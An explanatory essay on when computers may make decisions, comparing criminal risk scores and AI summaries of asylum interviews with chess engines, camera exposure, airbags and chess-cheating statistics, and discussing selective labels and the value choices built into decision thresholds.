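# When May Computers Decide? Criminal Sentencing and Asylum Compared with Chess Programs and Cameras

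## What does a computer do when it decides?

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer to make, or help make, a decision that a person would otherwise make alone. Much of it is old and uncontroversial. Cameras have set their own exposure for decades, and chess players at every level consult programs that play far better than they do. Courts and immigration offices adopted such systems later and met more resistance. Some American judges receive a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In Britain, the Home Office, the interior ministry, uses software to summarise what asylum seekers say in their interviews. Critics argue that people should make these decisions however good the software becomes. Defenders reply that judges and officials also make mistakes, and that being wrongly jailed or sent home is no better when a person made the decision.

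A photographer at a street market half-presses the shutter button, the camera measures the light and sets the exposure, and she takes the picture. If it comes out too dark, she takes another. Elsewhere, a caseworker opens the file of a man who fears arrest if he returns to his country. The file contains a long transcript of his interview and a short summary that a machine wrote. Asylum decision-makers spend a substantial amount of time on such transcripts, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), and the summary should save some of that time. Officially, the machine decides nothing. Norris's *Asylum* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that the tool is only an aid and that officers must still read all the evidence in the claim.

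On that account, the camera settles something and the summariser does not, yet most people would worry more about the summariser. This is partly because the stakes are higher, but whether the stakes explain the whole difference depends on what each machine does and what "deciding" means.

### Ability and power

The philosopher Moor (1979) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of making a decision in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, an early and still useful treatment of the term. In the narrow sense, to decide is simply to select a course of action, as when someone picks any card during a card trick. In the broad sense, deciding also includes finding out which courses are open, evaluating them, and choosing on the basis of that evaluation.

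Moor argues that computers can decide in more than the narrow sense, in which people can also "decide" by tossing a coin. His example is a checkers program written by the engineer Arthur Samuel. Samuel calculated that exploring the game completely would involve some 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take even a very fast machine 10²¹ centuries. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, a weighted sum in which each term stood for a configuration of pieces and squares. It adjusted the weights as it played many games, some against itself, until it beat a human champion. It found the available moves, evaluated them and selected one. Moor observes that a person could use the same polynomial, only much more slowly, and nobody would then deny that the person was deciding.

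Moor thinks a decision maker need not be conscious of deciding, because people often aren't. Drivers in heavy traffic, for example, make complex decisions while thinking about something else. The argument is persuasive within limits, but it relies on a fairly minimal idea of evaluation, in which a system compares options against a goal that somebody else supplied. This idea is practical because one can check whether any given system does all of this or only part of it.

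A further objection is that people decide and merely use computers to do it. Here Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions in the United States, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Either can exist without the other. A chess program on a spectator's laptop may find a better move than the champion on stage, but it has no power to make that move in the game. Two friends who agree to abide by a coin toss give power to an object with no ability to decide. People grant this power, and Moor writes, "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

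He also warns that people can misdescribe what they have delegated to a computer. A company spokesman might announce that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, when managers chose the percentage and the rule for making the cut, and the computer only identified the employees with the least seniority.

### How much a person hands over

A system's power over a decision can be divided into four degrees. The system may supply only *information*, as a light meter does when it displays a reading and the photographer adjusts the camera. It may make a *recommendation*, which a person can adopt or reject. It may set a *default*, which takes effect unless someone intervenes. Under *full automation*, nobody intervenes, either because nobody is watching or because the design doesn't allow it.

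According to Nikon's manual page *Shutter Speed and Aperture*, an ordinary camera in program mode sets both the shutter speed and the aperture. These settings are the default, but the user can turn a dial to get a different pair with the same exposure.

Information and recommendation are forms of decision support, in which the system informs a person who formally makes the decision. In delegation, the system's output wholly or largely settles the choice. The line between support and delegation is less firm in practice than on paper. A judge who adopts every recommendation has delegated the decision, whatever the rules call it. Information can also influence a decision more than its modest place among the four suggests, because a person who sees only part of a file can weigh only that part.

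### A chess engine searches and scores

A chess engine comes closest to Moor's broad sense. The documentation of Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human player, describes its core method, minimax. The program lists its possible moves and the opponent's replies to each, and gives every resulting position a number, positive if White is ahead and negative if Black is. It picks the move that leads to the best position for it after the opponent's best reply.

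Suppose a chess program playing White is choosing between a knight move and a bishop move, and Black has two possible replies to each. The replies to the knight move lead to positions worth +2.0 and −1.0 to White, and the replies to the bishop move lead to positions worth +0.5 and +0.3. A competent opponent would choose the reply that is worse for White, so the program scores the knight move at −1.0 and the bishop move at +0.3, and plays the bishop move.

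The program then repeats this process one half-move deeper, and again, for as long as time allows. White has 20 possible moves at the start of a game, and players usually have more in the middle, so even a program that scores millions of positions a second would stall at a depth of eight or ten half-moves if it followed every move. Engines search deeper by pruning, which means dropping lines that look poor. At a depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1, a version from December 2022, followed an average of about 1.5 moves at each step, or roughly 640 million positions in all. In a full search with 30 moves at each step, the number of positions would be 74 digits long. But pruning sometimes makes the engine miss a short forced checkmate that a full search would have found.

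For years, experts wrote the rules for scoring chess positions by hand, using familiar chess concepts. In 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced an alternative, a small neural network that learns to score positions from millions of examples. By version 19, released in 2026, Stockfish's developers were training the network on hundreds of billions of positions. Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, distinguishes more generally between explicit and implicit models. An explicit model predicts where a ball will land from the laws of mechanics, while an implicit one learns to predict it from many observed throws, as people do with snowballs. An engineer can read an explicit model line by line but can't read an implicit one that way, because it is a mass of numbers.

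This matters less in chess than one might expect, because the scores can be checked against results. A score of +1.0 in Stockfish now stands for a 50 percent chance of winning, estimated from games the engine played against an equally strong copy of itself. When the developers matched the new network against the handwritten rules over 60,000 fast games, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. The rules of chess define winning for both the engine and its opponent, so chess has what Moor calls a clear standard, one under which people can mark decisions right or wrong.

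### A camera solves an equation and follows a preference

An automatic camera does far less. It has two main controls over how much light reaches the sensor. The aperture is the opening in the lens, and its f-number, N, gets smaller as the opening gets wider. The shutter time, t, is how long the light comes in, in seconds. Photographers combine the two in a single figure, the exposure value:

EV = log₂(N² / t)

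Each step of one on this scale halves the exposure. To find the right value, the camera measures the scene's average brightness, L, and combines it with the sensor's sensitivity, S, and the meter's calibration constant, K. The settings are correct when N²/t equals L × S / K. On a bright but cloudy day, the scene might measure 1,000 candelas per square metre. With a sensitivity of 100 and the common constant of 12.5, the target for N²/t is 1,000 × 100 / 12.5, or 8,000.

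An aperture of f/8 with a shutter time of 1/125 of a second meets the target of 8,000 exactly, since 8² × 125 is 8,000. The exposure value is log₂(8,000), or about 12.97. Opening the lens to f/5.6 and halving the time to 1/250 of a second gives 31.36 × 250, or 7,840, and an exposure value of about 12.94. The difference arises because "f/5.6" is a rounded figure, and no one could see it in the picture. Settings of f/4 at 1/500 and f/11 at 1/60 would do about as well.

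The equation thus has several solutions, which produce different photographs. At f/8 more of the scene is sharp from front to back, while at 1/250 of a second a passing cyclist blurs less. Physics doesn't determine which is better, so the camera chooses according to a preference that the maker built in. *The PENTAX Hyper Control system*, Ricoh Imaging's guide for camera owners, calls these preferences program lines. A camera has a normal line, one that favours fast shutter speeds, and others that favour a deep or a shallow zone of sharpness. The owner may pick a line or let the camera select one.

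Measuring the exposure also involves judgement. The equation works well for typical daylight and less well for a city skyline at night, where most of the frame is black and the photographer has to find the best exposure by looking at the results. Somebody at the factory decided what a typical scene is, and anyone who automates a decision makes a similar judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that designers determine ahead of time how a system should decide and rarely see how its decisions affect individuals. A camera's owner, by contrast, sees the photograph and can adjust the exposure.

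### A risk score adds up points

A risk score is a number, computed from facts about a person, that estimates how likely some future event is. The best documented American example is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which judges use to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, not to set a sentence. Anyone can look up how the PSA assigns points. The company behind COMPAS, the best-known commercial rival, publishes little about how the tool works. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to the same simple structure, a weighted sum.

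Take an invented defendant, a man of 22 whom the police arrest for stealing a car. He is already on release awaiting trial on another charge. He has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, meaning a conviction for a lesser offence, and no felony or violent conviction. He has never been sentenced to jail or prison. Last year he missed a court hearing, and the court issued a warrant. The points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that supports the tool, give him these totals:

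| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No prior felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No prior violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
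| No older missed hearing | 0 | – | – |
| No prior sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **5 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **No violence flag** |

That is the entire computation. A clerk could do it with pen and paper, but the organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) strictly prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid human error.

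Small facts can change the result. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) uses a person's age at arrest, not at the time of the alleged offence. If the police had arrested this man a week after his twenty-third birthday, he would have 5 points for a new arrest instead of 7, and a scaled score of 4 instead of 5, for the same theft. If the charge were robbery, which counts as violent, his points for a new violent arrest would rise from 2 to 4, and the report would carry a violence flag. The pending charge adds more points to his total for a new arrest than any other item, although no court has convicted him of it.

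The developers derived the weights using logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each fact is associated with an outcome when the other facts stay the same. This method produces odds ratios, such as how many times higher the odds of a missed hearing are for people with a pending charge than for otherwise similar people without one. The developers then rounded these ratios to make scoring easier and the tool more general, according to Stanford Law School (2019). Race, ethnicity and geography earn no points, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Some of the facts that do earn points may still be correlated with them.

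A score such as 5 describes a group of people. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment*, a federal explainer, gives the example of a score that corresponds to a 60 percent risk of reoffending. This means that 60 percent of the people with that score in the study that tested the tool went on to reoffend. The score can't show which of them would do so.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use three symbols to distinguish the tool's prediction from the judge's. The tool computes its prediction from X, the recorded facts. The judge also has X, as well as U, information that no database holds, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also affected by ε, which is noise such as fatigue or irrelevant features of a defendant's manner. The tool misses U but avoids ε. In both cases the result is a prediction, not yet a decision.

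To turn an estimate into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the probability above which the answer changes from no to yes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think data cannot settle whether a 35 percent risk is high, because that is a normative question. With the PSA, local officials answer it in advance. According to *How the PSA Works*, the tool's official description, each jurisdiction must draw up a matrix that matches scores to conditions of release, but the judge may still weigh other information.

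In Moor's broad sense, the PSA hardly decides at all, because it doesn't compare courses of action such as release, supervision and detention. A chess engine decides much more, yet few people worry about it. Anyone who objects to risk scores must therefore be objecting to something other than how much the machine decides, perhaps to what the score leaves out or to the power people give it.

### A language model writes new text

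The caseworker's summary comes from a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text that produces new text in reply to a request. The model takes in the request and the transcript, computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next, and selects one. It adds the selection to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete.

Bolander gave the opening of a section of his own paper to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and had it continue. The result began as passable academic prose but within two paragraphs had turned into a battle scene from *Star Wars*. Current models keep to a long document far better, but their summaries are still new writing. Like software that only highlights passages, a model summarizing an asylum file can leave things out, but it can also reword what it includes.

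An asylum claimant might tell her interviewer that some men came to the house after the rains, perhaps in March, that her brother opened the door, and that they asked for him first and then for her. A summary might read: "In March, unknown men came to the claimant's home looking for her brother." Every word has some basis in what she said, but the summary omits her "perhaps" and the fact that the men also asked for her, on which her claim may depend. If another document in the file puts the visit in April, the officer will see a contradiction, even though she never said the visit was definitely in March.

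Errors of this sort are harder to catch than errors in a risk score. Checking the PSA means looking up nine facts, while checking a summary means reading the transcript, which is the work the summary was meant to shorten. Claimants are best placed to notice such a mistake. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that they may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary. There is also no single fixed summary to check. The software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same transcript can produce different summaries on different runs.

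In Moor's terms, the model makes thousands of narrow decisions about individual words and none about the asylum claim. The officer still has full power to grant or refuse the claim, but may lose some of the material for deciding in the broad sense if the summary replaces the transcript.

### What the judge and the asylum officer have to settle

A sentencing judge sets the punishment for someone already found guilty, and the law in most places gives the judge several aims. Desert means a penalty proportionate to the offence and the offender's blame. Deterrence means discouraging the offender and others from committing crimes. Public protection may require confining a dangerous person, and rehabilitation means helping the offender to live without crime. Federal law in the United States requires judges to consider all four but gives no formula for weighing them against each other.

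A risk score is relevant to part of this. Suppose that the car thief is convicted, and that a sentencing tool also treats youth as a sign of risk. The score bears directly on public protection and has some use in planning rehabilitation, but it doesn't measure what he deserves. It may even conflict with what he deserves, since his youth raises the score, while many courts treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider the young less to blame. Someone has to decide how much weight each of these considerations should get.

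An asylum officer, by contrast, decides whether a claimant is a refugee. The Refugee Convention of 1951 defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The person must also be unable or, because of that fear, unwilling to turn to that country for protection. The officer must find out what has happened to the claimant, why it happened, and what is likely to happen if the claimant goes back. The inquiry rests on the rule of non-refoulement, which forbids a state to return a person to a place where they face persecution or serious harm.

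The evidence in asylum cases is mostly testimony. People who flee seldom bring papers that prove their case, and governments do not give the people they persecute documents confirming it. Officers can check whether an account is consistent with itself and with other reports about the country. Then they must decide whether to believe a stranger, often speaking through an interpreter, about events that nobody else in the room saw.

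## Why are sentencing and asylum different from chess and photography?

A bad exposure ruins one picture, but a bad sentence can take years of someone's life, and a wrong refusal of asylum can lead to someone's death. These higher stakes don't fully explain why people keep such decisions for themselves, because people also trust machines with their lives.

An airbag controller uses sensors to measure how sharply a car is slowing down, and within a few hundredths of a second it either fires the airbag or doesn't. No driver could decide that quickly. The controller is sometimes wrong, and airbags have killed people, including children in front seats, in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Carmakers improved the sensors and parents moved their children to the back seat, but hardly anyone proposed that a person should decide instead. Airliners full of passengers have also been able to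 land themselves for decades in fog so thick that the pilots can barely see the runway.

Moor takes the point further by imagining that cars driven by computers kill far fewer people than cars driven by humans, and that the accident rate soars whenever a passenger takes over. He thinks there would then be a persuasive moral argument for not letting passengers take over at all. In his example, the high stakes count in favour of the machine. High stakes make every error more harmful, whoever commits it, so they are a reason to demand good evidence before delegating, but not a reason to prefer a human who does the job worse.

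### Reversal, consent and force

Irreversibility alone does not seem to separate sentencing and asylum from chess and photography. Nobody can give back a year in prison, but tournament players can't take back a move either, and an airbag can't unfire. A photographer can often retake a picture, but not one of a runner crossing the finish line. Courts can reverse many of their decisions. An appeal court can shorten a sentence, and a judge who has jailed a defendant before trial can release him a week later, which doesn't restore the week but prevents further damage. Someone has to notice the mistake first, however, so a right of appeal is worth much less where mistakes leave no trace.

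Consent seems a more promising explanation, but an incomplete one. A player chooses to study with a chess engine, while a defendant doesn't choose to have a risk score. This difference matters somewhat because people who choose a risk can usually stop taking it. But the public also accepts some machines that the people affected never chose. Bolander describes a Danish system that listens to emergency calls and warns the person answering when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. It raises false alarms and misses real cases, but it has increased the number of cardiac arrests detected while causing only a few unnecessary ambulance trips. Neither the caller nor the patient chooses whether the software listens.

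Consent would not make every delegated decision acceptable either. A defendant might let a computer sentence him if he had heard it was lenient. His victim and the public, in whose name the court punishes, could still ask whether the sentence was just.

Force alone doesn't explain the difference either. Courts and immigration offices can lock people up or deport them, which ordinary cameras and chess programs can't do, but the state also uses speed cameras to enforce the law. A speed camera measures a car's speed and photographs the number plate, and the owner receives a fine. Drivers complain about where the police put these cameras and who gets the money, but few argue that an officer should estimate the speed by eye, which would be less accurate. The police can test the camera against a car whose speed they know, and a driver who disputes the reading can challenge the test.

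A speed camera also cannot register that the driver was taking a woman in labour to hospital. If he thinks this should excuse him, he has to persuade a person, even though his speed is not in dispute. For the same small fine, people are happy to let a machine determine how fast he was driving, but not whether to excuse him.

### A chess program as a witness

Chess organisers similarly use engines to detect cheating. The same program that helps one player study at home can supply evidence that another had secret help during a game. The international chess federation, FIDE, relies on a detection method by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. The FIDE Ethics Commission's *Motivation*, its written reasons from March 2018 for convicting two players, explains how the method works.

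Regan first discards the standard opening moves, which players know by heart, and positions in which one side is already more than three pawns ahead. In each remaining position, an engine scores practically all the reasonable moves. A statistical model, trained on thousands of games, then estimates how likely an honest player of a given strength is to choose each one. Adding up the probabilities for the engine's preferred moves gives the number of times such a player would be expected to agree with the engine through skill alone. The z-score is how many standard deviations the player's actual number of agreements lies above that expected number. A standard deviation measures how much results vary by chance.

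Suppose, for simplicity, that an honest player has an even chance of agreeing with the engine in each of 250 positions. The player will agree 125 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.9. A player who agrees 150 times is 25 above that average, which gives a z-score of about 3.2. In real games the chances vary, because almost anyone will find the only sensible move in a position. Accusers have overlooked this. In 2006, Veselin Topolov's manager pointed out that about 78 percent of Vladimir Kramnik's moves in their world championship match were also the first choice of a program called Fritz. Most of those moves were forced, and the commission sanctioned both Topolov and his manager for an unsubstantiated accusation.

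The commission's written reasons from 2018 concern Ivan Tetimov, among others. He scored eight points in nine games at a tournament in Benidorm, Spain. For the last two hours of the ninth game, he held his left thumb over his left ear. The arbiters inspected his right ear and found nothing, but he refused to let them look in the left one. Nobody ever found a device. His games produced a z-score of about 4.5, which an honest player should reach about once in 300,000 performances. Repeating the test with a different engine gave only 3.0, or about once in 740. The commission considered that result slightly anomalous and banned him for two years. It wrote that it might have had to acquit him without the statistics.

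Odds of 300,000 to one describe how rare the score is among honest players. They are easily mistaken for the odds of guilt, and the commission warned against this. The commission needed to know what share of players with such a score are honest, which also depends on how many players cheat. Suppose that 100,000 performances include ten by cheats, all scoring above 4. An honest player scores that high about once in 32,000 performances, so about three honest players will also score above 4. A federation that banned all thirteen because of the 32,000-to-one odds would be wrong about nearly a quarter of them.

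FIDE's guidelines at the time therefore treated a score of 2.75 or more as strong support only if there was also physical evidence or suspicious behaviour. Regan thought a conviction on statistics alone would need a score above 5. Results from software that screens whole tournaments carry even less weight. According to the European Chess Union's *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (2025), a high screening score may justify looking further into a complaint, with a full test to follow if there is other evidence.

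The rules have since become harder on players. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume cheating whenever a validated method gives a z-score above the official threshold. Under an earlier wording, FIDE's *Annex 6.8*, the player has to rebut the presumption. Another version, FIDE's *Annex 7.8.2*, presumed cheating above 4.25 unless the player could prove fair play on the balance of probabilities. An honest player can offer a rival analysis or show that she prepared the moves at home, but she can't produce physical evidence that she wore no earpiece.

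None of this is necessary when arbiters find the device. At a festival in Ljubljana in 2025, they found a phone in a young player's shoe, with the position from his game open on it. In the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Alleged Cheating at 'Ljubljana Chess Festival 2025'* (2026), the panel set Regan's report aside as not relevant and imposed a two-year ban. By contrast, the chief executive of Chess.com has said that 70 percent of the website's bans are automatic, according to Front Office Sports' *How a huge cheating scandal altered the chess world*. The site was then closing roughly 18,000 to 35,000 accounts a month for cheating. Losing one's reputation in a public ruling is much worse than losing an account, so it makes sense that FIDE holds hearings and Chess.com mostly doesn't.

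The software is much the same in all these cases, but people use it to answer different questions. If they ask which move is best, they can test the answer against the rest of the game. The question of whether someone cheated also has a true answer, but the player may be the only person in the room who knows it.

### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards helps explain why sentencing and asylum differ from chess and photography. Under a clear standard, as in chess, people can judge decisions right or wrong, either individually or as a series. Moor's example is betting on a horse, which either wins or doesn't. Under a fuzzy standard, at least some decisions are hard to judge this way, such as the choice of a career. Many decisions fall between these extremes.

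Moor infers that when the standard is clear, a long and varied track record is enough to show competence. A bettor who routinely picks winners is good at it even if she cannot explain how, and her explanations would count for little if she routinely picked losers. Samuel's checkers program had beaten a champion, but in Moor's view it would have needed many more games against different opponents to establish its competence.

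When a standard is fuzzy, people can't count how many decisions were correct, so they have to rely more on the justifications. Nobody can say how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a student can ask why her essay got a B, and other people can judge whether the answer is good.

Computers can sometimes meet this demand too. Moor's example is MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give hospital patients. It contained over 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and it could show the doctor which rules had led to its advice. Experts disagree about some treatments, so there was no complete list of right answers to compare its advice with. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases. A doctor could check the program's reasons for a particular patient without knowing that figure.

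Moor thinks the same could in principle happen in court, where a computer might one day defend its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found the idea of a computer judge obscene. Moor's suggestion seems less fanciful than it did in 1979, but the computer's stated reasons would also have to be the ones that produced its ruling. MYCIN met this condition almost automatically, because its reasons were the rules that had produced its advice. A language model can write equally polished defences of a two-year sentence and a four-year one, so a court could learn little from good prose alone about how the model had reached its result.

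However, a fuzzy standard doesn't by itself make people object to a machine. There is no correct choice between a sharp background and a sharp cyclist, yet nobody demands reasons for a camera's choice. If the owner dislikes the picture, she can change the setting, and only her opinion has to count. A prisoner who dislikes his sentence can't simply change it, and other people's opinions of it count too.

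No single feature, then, separates the welcome machines from the unwelcome ones:

| Decision | Serious stakes | Easy to undo | Affected person chose the machine | Clear standard | Outcome usually visible | State force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure | No | Often | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Chess move in home study | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firing an airbag | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
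| Automatic landing | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speeding fine | Moderate | Yes | No | Yes, for the speed | Yes | Yes |
| Ban for chess cheating | Moderate | Partly | No | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Asylum claim | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Rarely | Yes |
| Prison sentence | Yes | Partly | No | Only for some aims | Only for some aims | Yes |

Sentencing and asylum combine two features that are each tolerable alone. An error seriously harms a person who can't decline the decision, and hardly anyone can show from results that the machine decides correctly. Airbags share the first feature, but crash tests can show that they work. A camera's owner has no objective test of beauty, but she can ignore the camera's choice.

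### An asylum claim has an answer that few people see

Sentencing and asylum lack a good track record for different reasons. Whether an asylum claimant would face persecution at home is largely a question of fact, so the standard seems clear. If security officers are waiting for him at the airport, an official who thought he was safe was mistaken. Asylum falls under an exception to Moor's rule about track records, which is that justifications become important even under a clear standard when the record is unavailable or people have reason not to trust it.

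An asylum office seldom learns whether it decided correctly. If it grants a claim, the claimant stays, and the persecution he feared can't happen to him. If it refuses and sends him home, the government seldom follows up on what happens to him, and he is unlikely to be able to report back if he is held in a secret prison. Researchers can test software that picks a town for an accepted refugee, because they can see later whether she finds work there, but they have no comparable way to test software that picks who counts as a refugee.

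Knowing exactly what happened to one man wouldn't show whether the office had judged his case correctly, because a well-founded fear concerns a risk. If one in ten people like him would be arrested on return, nine in ten would get home safely, and their safety would not prove the estimate wrong. Checking the estimate would require sending back a large group of people at risk and counting the arrests, which the principle of non-refoulement forbids.

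### Selective labels

Bail decisions have a milder and better studied form of this problem. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict, such as whether a defendant came to court. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the name "selective labels" to cases where people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, because a jailed defendant has no chance to stay away.

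An invented example shows how much this can hide. Judges in a city released 700 of 1,000 defendants and jailed the other 300. Police rearrested 140 of those released. Researchers later ran a new tool on the same files. It would also have released 700 defendants, 600 of whom the judges had released and 100 of whom they had jailed. Police rearrested 90 of the 600, but nobody knows what the other 100 would have done if released, because they were in jail.

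The tool would have had 90 rearrests if none of the 100 had been arrested again and 190 if all of them had, compared with 140 for the judges. The files are therefore consistent with the tool being either much better or much worse than the judges.

If released, the 100 might have behaved differently from other defendants with the same scores. The judges may have jailed them for reasons that no file records, such as a threat muttered in the courtroom. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) identifies this as the situation in which selective labels cause the most trouble. The people in jail then differ from the people outside in ways that matter for the prediction but that the data don't show.

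D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made small loans. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could check the repayment records to see which of them was right. But when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive, especially where an earlier decision screens people in or out.

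D'Amour also notes that the two kinds of error hurt different people. A false negative is a failure to flag someone to whom the predicted event does happen. In lending, this is a borrower who doesn't repay, and the lender sees the loss in its accounts. A false positive is a flag on someone to whom the event would not have happened, such as an applicant who is refused a loan they would have repaid. The applicant's loss isn't recorded in any accounts.

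The same asymmetry exists in court, with higher stakes. If a judge releases a man who then attacks someone, newspapers may cover the case for weeks. But if she jails a man who would have gone back to work and harmed no one, nobody else learns of the mistake, and she probably doesn't either. An official who corrects only the errors that come to light will tend to become too strict, and so will a system tuned to correct those errors.

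Experiments can recover part of the missing record. D'Amour's article discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly determine whether a judge sees a computer's advice. Researchers can use such a trial to work out exactly how much better or worse judges classify defendants with the advice than without it, even though outcomes are visible only for people who were free. For a computer acting alone, they can usually calculate only a range within which the difference must lie. The range widens as the number of people the computer would have released but the judges didn't increases. Courts can therefore hope for firmer evidence about decision support than about full delegation, which makes it harder to justify full delegation by pointing to a record.

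### A deserved sentence has nothing to check against

A sentencing court faces selective labels too, because it can't observe whether a man it imprisons would have stolen cars if he had been free. But this affects only the part of the sentence that concerns risk. Desert is a different problem, since no event, observed or not, would show that a sentence was deserved.

Suppose the car thief from the earlier example gets eighteen months and never offends again. The sentence may have deterred him, or he may have stopped simply because he grew older. With a complete record of his later life, a court could answer almost every factual question about the sentence. It still could not tell from that record whether eighteen months was a fair punishment for stealing a car, or whether six months or two years would have been fair instead.

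Developers could instead train a system on past sentences and count it as correct whenever it agrees with the judges. Its track record would then measure only how well it imitates them. If judges had long been too harsh on young thieves, the system would score well for being just as harsh and lose points for recommending fairer sentences.

A more common approach is to predict something that does leave a record and let the court decide how to use the prediction. As *Judging facts, judging norms* observes, courts already use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgements on bail, sentencing and probation. But even the facts are less reliable than they seem. *Ground(less) Truth* treats rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. A burglar whom the police never catch is counted as not having reoffended, while an innocent man whom they arrest is counted as having done so.

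On Moor's reasoning, both asylum and sentencing decisions therefore need justifications, but the prospects for doing without them are better for asylum. A government could discover some of its errors by learning more about what happens to people after it refuses them asylum, whereas no amount of follow-up on offenders would show what sentences they deserved.

### The value choice in a threshold

Even if someone overcame all the difficulties with evidence and could give an asylum officer a reliable probability that a claimant would face persecution on return, the officer would still have to decide how high that probability must be to grant asylum.

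Let R be the cost of wrongly refusing a person who would face persecution, and G the cost of wrongly granting protection to a person who wouldn't. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the officer refuses, she makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × R. If she grants, she makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × G. Granting is the better choice when refusing would cost more:

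p × R > (1 − p) × G

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (G + R) > G, and so:

p > G / (G + R)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent.

| How bad is a wrongful refusal, compared with a wrongful grant? | Grant when the probability exceeds |
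|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 25% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

A computer can do this division, but someone must first supply the ratio, and a larger archive of asylum files wouldn't contain it. One official thinks mainly of a claimant who may die, while another worries that wrongful grants will weaken public support for asylum and so harm later refugees. They could agree on every probability and still decide half their cases differently. Officials who choose a threshold of 50 percent because it sounds neutral are in effect judging that sending someone to be tortured is exactly as bad as letting someone stay who would have been safe at home. A programmer who leaves a system at a default of 50 percent makes the same judgment, perhaps without noticing.

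A threshold of 10 percent resembles a well-known remark in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). The case concerned a woman from Nicaragua whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned there for his political activities. She feared the same treatment. An immigration judge rejected her claim because she had not shown a clear probability of persecution, which in practice meant a chance of more than half.

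The Court held that this was the wrong test for asylum, because a person can have a well-founded fear of something that will probably not happen. It cited the legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen, who imagined a country where every tenth adult man is put to death or sent to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escaped would plainly have a well-founded fear of going back. The justices added that a claimant can still meet the United Nations definition even if he "only has a 10% chance of being shot, tortured, or otherwise persecuted".

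The match with the nine-to-one ratio is a coincidence of round numbers. The Court relied on the ordinary meaning of "fear", the history of the Refugee Act of 1980, and the international definition that Congress meant to adopt. It didn't compare how bad the two errors would be. It also didn't make 10 percent the official threshold, but spoke of a "reasonable possibility" and left "well-founded fear" to take on a more concrete meaning case by case.

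The law the Court described would be hard to derive from the formula. Besides asylum, American law offered withholding of deportation, which required a claimant to show that persecution was more likely than not. The danger to her was the same under both provisions, so the formula would have given them the same threshold. The justices explained the different thresholds by noting that withholding was mandatory for anyone who qualified, while asylum was at the Attorney General's discretion. A woman with a 30 percent chance of persecution could thus qualify for asylum, be refused it as a matter of discretion, and have no right to withholding either. This may seem unsatisfactory, but it is a political settlement about who gets what protection, and nobody could have computed it from the risks.

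Chess tribunals face a similar choice. FIDE's ethics commission requires "comfortable satisfaction" that a player cheated. This standard lies between the civil one, under which guilt need only be more likely than innocence, and the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It moves closer to the criminal standard as the accusation gets more serious and a wrongful conviction would do more harm.

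Sometimes people even have to choose how many thresholds to have. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and Feller (2017) found that the pretrial detention rule that most improves public safety detains every defendant above a single risk threshold. Several popular definitions of racial fairness, such as those meant to reduce the share of Black defendants wrongly classified as high risk, require different thresholds for different races. A computer can find the best rule for either aim, but it can't calculate how much safety a community should give up for how much equality.

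### Who sets the goals?

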